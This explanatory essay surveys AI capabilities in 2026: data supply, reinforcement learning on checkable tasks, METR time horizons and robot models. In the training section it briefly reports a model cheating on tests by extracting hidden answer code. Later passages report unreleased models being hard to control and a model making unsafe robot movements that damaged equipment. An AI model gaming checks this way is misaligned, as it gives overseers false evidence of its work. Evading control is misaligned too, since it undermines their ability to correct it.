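By this count, a four-year-old has seen about 50 times as much data as the largest language models had been trained on. LeCun argued that text is too scarce and carries too little information per second to teach a system how the world works. Video is highly repetitive, but he considers that an advantage because a system that learns by predicting missing parts needs patterns that repeat.

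In the 2026 version of the comparison, the child no longer receives more data than the internet's text contains. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives about 10¹⁴ bytes for all the text on the internet and about the same for the child's vision. For the vision figure to be right, each nerve fibre would have to carry about one byte a second instead of ten. The comparison can only be approximate, because its result depends so heavily on this uncertain rate.

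Raw bytes are also a poor measure of how much someone learns. Even at the lower rate, a child who stares at a blank wall for a minute takes in about 120 megabytes, as much data as the text of a couple of hundred novels.

The video model V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, but it still did far worse than people on tests designed to prevent shortcuts. A child sees more sharply than the model does, but a shortage of video still seems unlikely to be the main thing holding machines back.

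The difference in quantity is much larger for language. Frank (2023) estimates that language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children do. He suggests that children may need less because they start with some concepts, connect words to what they sense, and learn by interacting with other people. If he is right, recording more hours can't replace all of these advantages.

The content of the hours may matter as well. *Learning Intuitive Physics Requires More Than Visual Data* reports that a V-JEPA model trained on video from a camera worn by a child performed about as well on basic physics as the leading models, with 0.01% of their data. This could mean that a child's view of the world is unusually instructive. But the leading models still do worse than people at intuitive physics, so the result could also mean that the extra video helped them little.

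### Why hours are not equal

An hour of reading can convey far more than an hour of direct experience, because writers have already picked out what matters. A physics textbook, for example, condenses centuries of experiments. Reading that glass bottles break on concrete takes two seconds, much less time than finding out by dropping them.

Video is less condensed, and it doesn't show how hard a hand is gripping or which command would make a robot's wrist move the same way. Touch sensors could supply some of this information, but data from them is scarce. Huxiu's *拆解具身的100万小时* (2026), a record of a discussion among Chinese robotics specialists, mentions one touch dataset of about 3,000 hours.

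One hour of a robot's experience can also be far more useful than another. Peng Pai, one of the specialists, said that 100 kilometres on an empty road at midday might teach a self-driving system almost nothing. A single plastic bag at a busy market junction might teach it more, by revealing that its cameras and laser sensor give conflicting readings of soft obstacles. Teleoperation sites produce plenty of data that teaches little. At one site in Shandong, operators repeat the same sequence of movements more than a thousand times.

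This is a good reason to distrust targets for total hours. Maniformer's founder has estimated that robots need about 100 million hours of data for general ability comparable to GPT-3.5's. His company sells such data. Peng pointed out that figures like this often come from converting the number of tokens that language models needed, so nobody can yet verify or refute them.

A few good examples can replace many hours of trial and error. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand learned to hammer a nail. With rewards for each partial success, it needed 50 hours of training and still hammered awkwardly. After 25 human demonstrations, it needed about six hours and hammered better.

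Simulated hours count only as far as the skill transfers to the real world. In the example at the start of this section, the simulations produced 150 times as much experience as the robots. They would still supply more useful experience if a simulated hour were worth only 1% of a real one, but not if it were worth 0.5%. Simulations easily supply more useful experience for walking, but an hour of folding cloth in a simulator with unrealistic cloth may be worth nothing.

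A project at the Allen Institute for AI falls between these cases. Researchers generated 5,704 hours of simulated practice in 94,200 environments, and the resulting model could put a real apple on a real plate. They did not attempt tasks that involve cloth, rope, food or fitting a peg into a hole, because simulators don't yet model these well enough.

### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard estimate of how much text exists, which the team revised in 2024. They estimated that Google's index covers 250 billion web pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of plain text. At 4 bytes per token, that comes to roughly 440 trillion tokens. Their median estimate, which allows for uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion.

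Epoch AI, the research group behind the estimate, thought that developers could train on only 10% to 40% of this text, after removing duplicates, without making their models much worse. But a model can benefit from training on the same text several times. After adjusting for both, the group estimates the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, and thinks the true figure is probably between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. At the reading speed used earlier, one person would need about 1.7 million years to read 300 trillion tokens.

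The largest training sets in 2024 contained about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold each year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in 2028. Epoch AI gives an 80% chance that developers will use up the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032. They could do so sooner if they train small models on unusually large amounts of text, which costs more at first but makes the models cheaper to run.

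The 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, still repeats the range from 2026 to 2032, according to Data Stewards. But the group that made this forecast was wrong in 2022, when it expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. Researchers later found that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated collections, and that models can reuse text without much harm.

Elon Musk has said that AI has exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes this, and notes that almost all language models learned from the public web. Private messages and company records contain much more text, but Epoch AI doubts that developers will use them on a large scale, because doing so raises legal problems and competing companies control them.

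Laboratories have several ways to keep going. They pay for good text, as Fortune (2024) reported, and they can train larger models on the same amount of it, though Epoch AI expects the benefit of larger models to level off eventually. They can also use more video. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's video is equivalent to 1,350 trillion tokens, at 30 tokens a second. That would be 1.4 million years of video, 40 times Goldberg's figure for YouTube, so at least one of the two estimates is probably far off.

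Models can also write their own training data. In 2024 Epoch AI thought this had reliably improved only fairly narrow abilities, such as mathematics and programming. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) says that on open-ended subjects, generated text is less varied than human writing and nobody can reliably check its quality. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answers and discard the wrong ones, so laboratories can keep producing useful data even after they have used all the human text.

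## How far have laboratories got with AI that has no body?

By December 2026, AI without a body had proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance, solved 49 of 50 problems on a test of research-level physics and finished programming tasks that take a person about a week. It was still worse than people at judging which research is worth doing, and it often failed at the ordinary work of the companies that built it. Much of this unevenness comes from how laboratories train it, because a model can practise far more on tasks where a computer can check its answers.

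### Practice on tasks a computer can check

After pretraining a model on human records, laboratories train it further by reinforcement learning. The leading American companies keep most of the details secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek has published the method behind R1, a model it released in 2025. In simplified form, one round of training on a programming task works like this:

1. The training program gives the model a task, such as writing code that finds the shortest route between two towns, and has it make eight attempts. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
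2. A computer runs each attempt on test cases with known answers. An attempt that passes them all earns a reward of 1, and any other attempt earns 0.
3. The training program works out how much better or worse each attempt was than the group: advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.
4. It adjusts the model's numbers so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become slightly more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage slightly less likely.
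5. The updated model moves on to the next task.

Suppose two of the eight attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Laboratories therefore need tasks that the model can solve only some of the time, and harder ones as it improves. A network without pretraining would almost never write a working program, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from.

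DeepSeek used this method to train an early version of R1, without first training it on worked solutions. The model's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from about 16% to over 70%.

Mathematics has an even stricter checker. In the programming language Lean, a mathematician or a model writes a proof in enough detail for a computer to verify every step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker, according to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) by David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. A limited stock of human text therefore matters much less in this field.

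Laboratories train software-using agents in a similar way, but an agent may have to open files, run commands and read error messages before it receives any reward. Etzioni's softbots worked in the same kind of environment in the 1990s. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

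A serious drawback of automatic checks is that a model can learn to pass them without doing the job. The evaluation group METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A better-written test can prevent a particular trick, but only after someone has noticed it.

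### Copies and home-made problems

A trained model is a file, so a company can copy it to thousands of computers, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. Robots can share software too, but each one needs its own motors. Software agents are also typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

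Software can also produce the problems. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe FormulaForest, a system they built to generate theoretical-physics problems with solutions and marking schemes. They trained a fairly small open model on its output, and the model's score on FrontierScience, a science test from OpenAI, rose from 61% to 72%.

### Results in mathematics and physics

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean and also covered a more general form of the hypothesis. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann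 Hypothesis* (November 2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Michael Rubinstein used separate computer checks to confirm both this proof and a later version of 76,000 lines.

Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

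OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, also written in Lean, showed that the equations of fluid flow can break down in a finite time. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that hours before OpenAI announced the proof, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described his own progress with Alpöge on the same subject, and that this work built on a research programme two other mathematicians had started. AI is solving problems that people could not, but often starts from ideas people have already developed.

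Famous problems are a poor sample of everyday research, because a company can try many and announce the successes. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, offer a more systematic test. They asked experts for 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics with answers that are easy to check but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring specialty considerably longer. The agents received no hints. This is how many problems each one solved:

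| Model | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's answers cost an average of $2.33 each. It failed only one problem, which gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it. No other model solved that problem either. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's other answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. Each agent took the test only once, so small differences between the scores may be due to chance.

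The models did almost as well without web search, even on problems that depend on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized much of the research literature. But memory alone would not have been enough. The expected method for one problem, about fluid flowing over a flat plate, was to set up a three-dimensional simulation, solve the flow equations numerically and measure the resulting patterns. An agent that has never touched water can work out how it flows if it knows the equations and has time to compute. Guessing at a glance whether a cup will tip over is a different ability, which the 50 problems do not test.

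Models did less well on PHYRD. Zhang and colleagues used it to test five models on 63 problems that required deriving published results and 43 that required working out what follows when the theoretical conditions change. The models fully solved 49% to 68% of the first kind and, without tools, 19% to 74% of the second. Tools helped most of the models complete more of the second kind, but their answers still contained conceptual errors and left out parts of the argument. PHYRD also grades the steps, while TheoPhysEval grades only the final answer, which may explain part of the difference.

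### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR expresses an AI's ability as a "time horizon". It gives agents a set of tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and computer security, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures, which can be written as:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, b controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks, and h is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals h. If b were 1, the agent would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as h. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. The 50% is an average over tasks of that length, and the chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. On tasks of about its own horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded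 at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 was about two and a quarter hours. By January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon on METR's chart, at about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing that month that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she thought her guess was much too low.

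By then METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

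Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. A forum post from earlier in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, had found the same rate and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of the computing budget. The reasoning is that a laboratory can easily multiply its spending on something that takes 1% of its budget, but not on something that takes half. No clear sign of the slowdown had appeared by November, though it may still come.

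The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. METR (2026) acknowledged that, in the January version of its test, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data with this uncertainty included in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

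Equal steps on the chart also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes part of the early progress look more impressive than it was, but it doesn't explain the recent progress, which has been in the harder range.

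### AI that does AI research

If models can do the research that improves models, the laboratory route could speed itself up. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) gives the most detailed figures. It estimates how often OpenAI's agents completed, without help, the research tasks that staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

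Success rates varied widely around the average. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Both kinds of work take place entirely on computers, so the lack of a body cannot explain the difference.

These figures are also much lower than METR's tests would suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from inside OpenAI and Google to calculate the length of real task that agents complete 80% of the time. According to Faisal, the results were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. The same models' estimated results on METR's tests were 33 and 41 times longer.

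Some of this gap comes from measuring different things. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and METR compares the agents with skilled people who are new to the project. A researcher at OpenAI hands over work that may depend on last week's conversation, some of which may be impossible for anyone. Real work is like that, so the lower figures are the better guide to whether an AI could replace a researcher. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from the research group Epoch AI, where none of the six models tested on the group's own work met the standard it expects of employees.

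METR's November update included tasks that require judgment, and the models did badly on them too. One task was to design new AI tests for METR, whose staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. Faisal notes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

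Even uneven help can speed up research, though the tasks that AI does badly then limit the gain. If the steps happen one after another, and AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by this factor:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

If AI does half of a project's work ten times as fast, the whole project runs about 1.8 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast AI could only double its speed. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, the project runs about 5.3 times as fast. The last few tasks that still need people therefore greatly limit the speed-up, which could grow suddenly once AI learns to do them.

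A METR study of Anthropic suggested that AI might already be doubling the pace of AI progress there, according to Newsroom America. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence, so outsiders can't judge this properly. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, takes the acceleration seriously enough to have asked companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules.

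### Which of the weaknesses need a body?

Silver and Sutton argue that relying on human data limits what an AI can learn. An AI trained only on the thought of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events as the work of spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond these ideas by testing them against the world, which a machine that only imitates people cannot do. Having people rate the machine's answers doesn't remove the limit, because the machine won't be rewarded for a good idea that the raters fail to appreciate.

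Silver and Sutton propose that agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years. This has already worked in mathematics, where models have gone beyond what people knew by training with a proof checker. That result supports the case for learning from experience, but it also shows that the experience can be digital.

Natural science is harder, because no program can check whether a new theory is true of the world. Someone has to do experiments. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent that remotely operates a telescope or a laboratory's robotic arm, and an assistant that uses the user's heart rate and sleep to learn whether its health advice works. These agents need instruments and sensors but hardly a body, and people could carry out many of the experiments for them. If an AI could reach human-level reasoning only through long practice with such an arm,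 it would be fair to count that as a success for the robot route. So far, though, what agents lack in physics seems to be good judgment about problems rather than practice with equipment. Chandra and colleagues say that agents have not yet produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. In their experience, which they admit they cannot quantify, agents choose problems poorly and are bad at switching to an easier question when the first one proves too hard.

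Research taste is difficult to train because it is difficult to reward. A proof can be checked within minutes, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was good, and a body wouldn't shorten the wait. Expert ratings might help, though they could again limit the AI to the experts' level. Letting an agent run many small projects and see which ones produce useful results might also help.

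Models also learn poorly on the job. A new employee picks up the habits and unwritten rules of a workplace over months, while a model's parameters usually stay fixed after training. The model can keep notes and reread them, but that is a clumsy substitute for learning. Models have become good at learning over shorter periods, however. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 99.9%, at a cost of $18,817. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted.

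LeCun asks why no machine can learn to drive as quickly as a teenager. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is a partial answer, since it learned the games without a body or prior practice. But human players got through about nine games in 90 minutes, so each game tests only roughly ten minutes of learning, whereas a job requires someone to remember in June what went wrong in January. An agent could do that without a body, but it would have to keep interacting with the same people and projects and be able to change as a result.

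Better checks, longer experience and lasting memory would therefore address most of the known weaknesses of bodiless AI. The main exception is knowledge of how things feel and respond to force, which recordings still capture badly. A laboratory could build an AI that excels at mathematics without this knowledge, but strong AI also has to reason about the physical world as well as people do. The tests on which models scored highly in 2026 barely cover that.

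### The models that outsiders can't see

METR's chart covers only public models, which are not the strongest. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell, and that the unreleased models have been hard to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest ones can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future models internal. OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

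"Far more powerful" is vague, since an internal model might be much better at mathematics and still have poor judgment. Employees may also overrate what they have built. But if a company did develop strong AI, it would have an obvious use for it in its own research and possibly good reasons not to release it, so the public might not find out for months.

Outsiders would probably see evidence of an internal model's mathematical ability sooner than evidence of its good judgment. A company can publish a proof without releasing the model that found it, as OpenAI did with Navier–Stokes, and anyone can check the proof. There is no equivalent proof of good judgment, so someone independent would have to work with the model for weeks to assess it and then be free to publish the results. METR was only partly able to do this at Anthropic.

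## What have robots learned, and does a robot's experience make it smarter?

Robots can now fold shirts, make espresso and pick out parts on a working car production line. They owe much of this to what their models learned from the web before being trained to control a robot. Practice with a body has made models better at controlling bodies, but no experiment seems to have shown that it makes them better at reasoning in general.

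### Cog and the robot hand

In 1993 Rodney Brooks and his colleagues at MIT started building Cog, a humanoid with a head, arms and a torso but no legs. Brooks's earlier robots had behaved more like insects, and he now aimed directly at human-like intelligence. The team believed that human thought depends on the shape and movements of the human body, and that people would teach a robot more naturally if it looked and moved somewhat like them.

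Cog learned to follow moving objects with its eyes, reach for things and turn a crank. In one of the last experiments, Paul Fitzpatrick and Giorgio Metta had it poke objects on a table. It is hard to tell from a still picture where a toy ends and the table begins, but anything that moves together when poked is probably one object. So Cog's arm helped it make sense of what it saw. The project ended in the early 2000s far from its goal, but a program without a body wouldn't have come close either with the computers and learning methods of the time.

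In 2019 OpenAI tried again, with a five-fingered robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, so the neural network only had to move the fingers. The network had practised for the equivalent of about 13,000 years in a simulation that kept varying the size of the cube, the friction and other conditions. The real hand succeeded 60% of the time when the cube needed 15 turns, but only 20% of the time when it needed 26.

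In 2021 OpenAI confirmed that it had closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led the team, said they had hoped to get very far with data the robots generated themselves, but a shortage of data held them back. Other fields had plenty of data, and pretraining had turned out to be a way to make models intelligent with far fewer resources. He still believed in the team's approach to robots, but didn't think it was the best use of a company trying to build AGI.

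### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but couldn't see or move around as well as a one-year-old. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed it to evolution. Animals have been perfecting sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both extremely well and don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is so recent that people are still bad at it, so a machine doesn't have to be very good to match them.

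The success of language models suggests that the paradox may instead come from a lack of data, since people have written down a great deal of their reasoning but recorded very little of how they move. If that is the main reason, robots should improve quickly as companies collect more recordings. If the main reason is evolution, movement will remain difficult for robots even with good data.

### How a model turns a picture into a movement

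Google's RT-2, from July 2023, was the first model to carry the name "vision-language-action model". It started as a language model that could also interpret images, and Google trained it further on recordings of teleoperated robots. To move a can of Coca-Cola to a photograph of Taylor Swift, it worked like this, as Lee describes:

1. A program sent the model a picture from the robot's camera and asked what action the robot should take to move the can to Taylor Swift.
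2. The model replied with a short string of numbers, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". Three of them set the position of the gripper, three set its angle and one opened or closed it.
3. The robot moved its arm a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the program asked the same question again. A task could take dozens of rounds.

The model predicted the numbers in the same way as other tokens, so it could use what it knew from text and pictures when choosing them. It had learned how to push a can from the robot recordings, but none of them included Taylor Swift, so its knowledge of what she looked like came from the web.

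Google tested how much web data helped RT-2 by training versions with and without it. On unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, a model with 5 billion parameters that learned only from robot recordings succeeded 9% of the time. A model of the same size that also learned from the web succeeded 44% of the time, and a larger one 63%. The web data helped RT-2 apply movements it already knew, such as picking something up, to objects it had never seen, but it didn't teach RT-2 new movements, such as folding a towel.

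Some of RT-2's developers left Google to found Physical Intelligence, which released a model called π0.7 in April 2026. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a more elaborate process:

1. A planning model breaks an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into small steps, such as "open the fridge door". A person can also give the steps one at a time.
2. An image generator produces pictures of what the cameras should see when the step is complete. These can show how to grip the handle, which the words leave out. The generator makes new pictures when the step changes, or after four seconds.
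3. The main model receives the real camera images, with several seconds of history, the positions of the robot's joints, the generated pictures and a written prompt.
4. A smaller network called the action expert produces the next 50 movements, which is one second of motion for most of the robots.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 of these while the model prepares the next set.

The action expert has to deal with the fact that there is often more than one good movement. If half of the demonstrators reached around a cup from the left and half from the right, a network that learned the average would knock the cup over. Physical Intelligence avoids this with a method called flow matching. During training, a program mixes each recorded movement with random noise:

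mixture = τ × movement + (1 − τ) × noise

Here τ is a number between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the difference between the movement and the noise. To control the robot, it starts with pure noise and takes five small steps in the directions it predicts. Depending on the starting noise, the result can be the left-hand route or the right-hand one, but rarely the middle.

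π0.7 also learns from failures. People label each recording with its quality, from 1 to 5, and mark any mistakes, and the prompt includes these labels along with the speed. The model learns what both good and bad attempts look like. When it runs, the operator simply asks for quality 5, high speed and no mistakes.

### Folding a shirt with unfamiliar arms

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded laundry with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, though its training data included only other tasks on these arms. The company had collected most of its folding data with small, light robots, and the UR5e arms are much longer and heavier. This test is the best evidence that such a model learns something more general than a list of movements.

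For comparison, the company asked ten of its most experienced teleoperators to fold a shirt with the same arms. They averaged 375 hours of practice with various robots but had never tried this task on these arms. The teleoperators succeeded 80.6% of the time, and π0.7 succeeded 80%. On the small robots, operators often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the large arms, π0.7 approached the cloth from straight above, a method that suited those arms better and that nobody had demonstrated for folding.

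This is a fair comparison of first attempts at remote control, but it doesn't show that π0.7 folds as well as a person. People using their own hands would hardly ever fail, and the operators would probably have improved after a few shirts. Still, the model had adapted a skill to a different body, and repeating recorded movements would not have worked.

π0.7 also managed some tasks for which the company had deliberately collected no robot data. It could push down the plunger of a coffee press or wipe a pair of headphones without help. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, but it could when a person talked it through the steps. The company then used records of such coaching to train the planning model, which could give the instructions itself from then on.

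Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90% on familiar tasks and are between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They admit that it is hard to be sure which tasks are new. The training data is so large that it may include something very similar to an "unseen" task.

### From the laboratory to the factory

Google DeepMind has released a series of robot models since March 2025. In July 2026 it split the work between models that move the robot and a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which can plan tasks that last several minutes. Google DeepMind (2026) said that a smaller version, which runs on the robot, could adapt to a completely new body with a few hours of data.

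DeepMind's current model for movement, Gemini Robotics 2.5, came out on 10 November 2026. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that the company tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. Its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than the previous model's, depending on the type of task, and it worked 20% to 30% faster. These improvements are relative, so a rise in success rate from 20% to 40% would count as a 100% improvement, even though the robot would still fail most of the time.

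The company also gave one absolute figure, a 96% success rate for a humanoid called Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from mixed bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed them. Google DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or whether it kept up with the line. If a success means placing a single bracket correctly, a robot that has to place 20 of them would finish without an error only 44% of the time.

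Industrial robots have done more reliable work than this for decades, but only with parts in fixed positions. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a survey from November 2026, uses a six-level scale of independence, from remote control at level 0 to a robot that can work anywhere at level 5. At level 3, a robot follows spoken or written instructions through several steps, and a person must step in when it asks. At level 4, it finishes whole jobs and recovers from routine failures without anyone on site. The survey found no evidence of a robot that had kept up level 4 across a broad range of work.

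### Does more data make robots predictably better?

Language models improve smoothly with more data, so developers can estimate the benefit before they pay for the data. If robots improved in the same way, making up for the lack of recordings would be expensive, but developers could predict how much it would help.

Generalist AI reported such a pattern in November 2025 for GEN-0, the model it had trained on 270,000 hours of manipulation. The company gave different versions of the model different amounts of this data, then trained each a little further on specific tasks and measured how accurately it predicted the next movement. The error followed a power law:

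error = (C ÷ D)^α

D is the amount of data, and C and α are constants that the company fitted to its results. If α were 0.3, ten times as much data would halve the error. Models with about 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 7 billion or more kept improving. Generalist AI linked this to Moravec's paradox and suggested that a model may need to be fairly large before more data does much to improve its physical skill.

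This is encouraging for the robot route, but a robot could predict almost every movement correctly and still fail a task, for example by dropping a glass because of one bad grip. The curve also comes from a company with a strong interest in showing that its data is valuable.

Physical Intelligence found that the kind of data matters as well as the amount. It trained π0.7 on the best 30% of its laundry recordings, then on the best 50%, the best 80% and all of them. When the recordings were labelled for quality and speed, the model improved each time, even though the average quality of the recordings fell. Without the labels, more data could make the model worse. In another test, removing the most varied 20% of the robot data hurt its performance on new tasks far more than removing a random 20%. A thousand hours of different chores may therefore be more useful than many thousands of hours of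 the same one.

### A language model takes the controls

In September 2026 there was a more direct test of what robots can gain from general models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, let GPT-6 Astra control two simulated robot arms with no specialized robot model in between. At each turn Astra received pictures from three cameras and the positions of both grippers, and chose where to move them. Ordinary software then planned the path of the arms. The researchers had not trained Astra for the job. They ran it 50 times on each of the 42 tasks in RoboDojo, a robot benchmark, and compared it with 40 models that had learned from robot data. These are the success rates for Astra and the best of those models, DM0.5:

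| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Unfamiliar conditions | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Astra's results fit Moravec's paradox. Astra solved 40% of the tasks in which the robot arms had to complete an equation, while DM0.5 solved none. But at building a tower of blocks, Astra succeeded 2% of the time and the best robot model 79%. In one failed attempt, Astra knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block.

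Astra could also correct itself. When the researchers mirrored the camera images, it still completed six of eight tasks it had managed before. When they reversed the directions of its commands without telling it, it completed four. In one of these runs, it wrote a note that it had confused forwards and backwards. But showing it an example of the task beforehand lowered its success rate from 23% to 18%, or to 13% if the example was in words. Developers have designed several robot models to learn from a single example, including GEN-1.5, a successor to GEN-0.

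The comparison was not entirely equal, because Astra received a short description of each task and its scoring, and the robot models did not. The experiment also can't rule out that OpenAI included robot recordings in Astra's original training. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored only 0.9% with the same controls, so the improvement came from something that changed between the two models.

Other tests gave mixed results. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 57.1% of attempts on RoboLab-120, compared with 28.0% for π0.5, the best vision-language-action model in that comparison. But *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found Astra far behind trained robot models on another benchmark, RoboCasa GR1. Zhang and colleagues cut short their official test on real robot arms because Astra kept making unsafe movements, some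 of which damaged the equipment.

General models are improving fast, however. In November Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded 64.9% of the time on RoboDojo, compared with 29.8% for Astra under the same conditions. A company that spent years collecting robot data probably didn't expect a chatbot to outperform it. But 易 (2026) writes in *梁文锋、闫俊杰、杨植麟，集体盯上机器人* that such models are still too slow, expensive and unreliable for a factory.

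OpenAI started a new robotics team in 2024, and at the beginning of 2026 it expected the next breakthrough to come from video models such as Sora. It then found that general models like Astra could control robots directly. In November it dissolved its separate robotics team for the second time, 易 reports, and moved the researchers into its core research department. OpenAI had once given up on robots because they were a slow way to reach general intelligence, but it now expected general models to provide most of the intelligence robots need.

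### Does robot data improve general reasoning?

For work on robots to lead to strong AI, experience with a body would have to do more than improve control of that body. A model that had spent years handling objects would also have to reason better about new situations, at least physical ones. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 only on robot tasks, so their results can't show whether folding shirts made it better at anything besides robot tasks.

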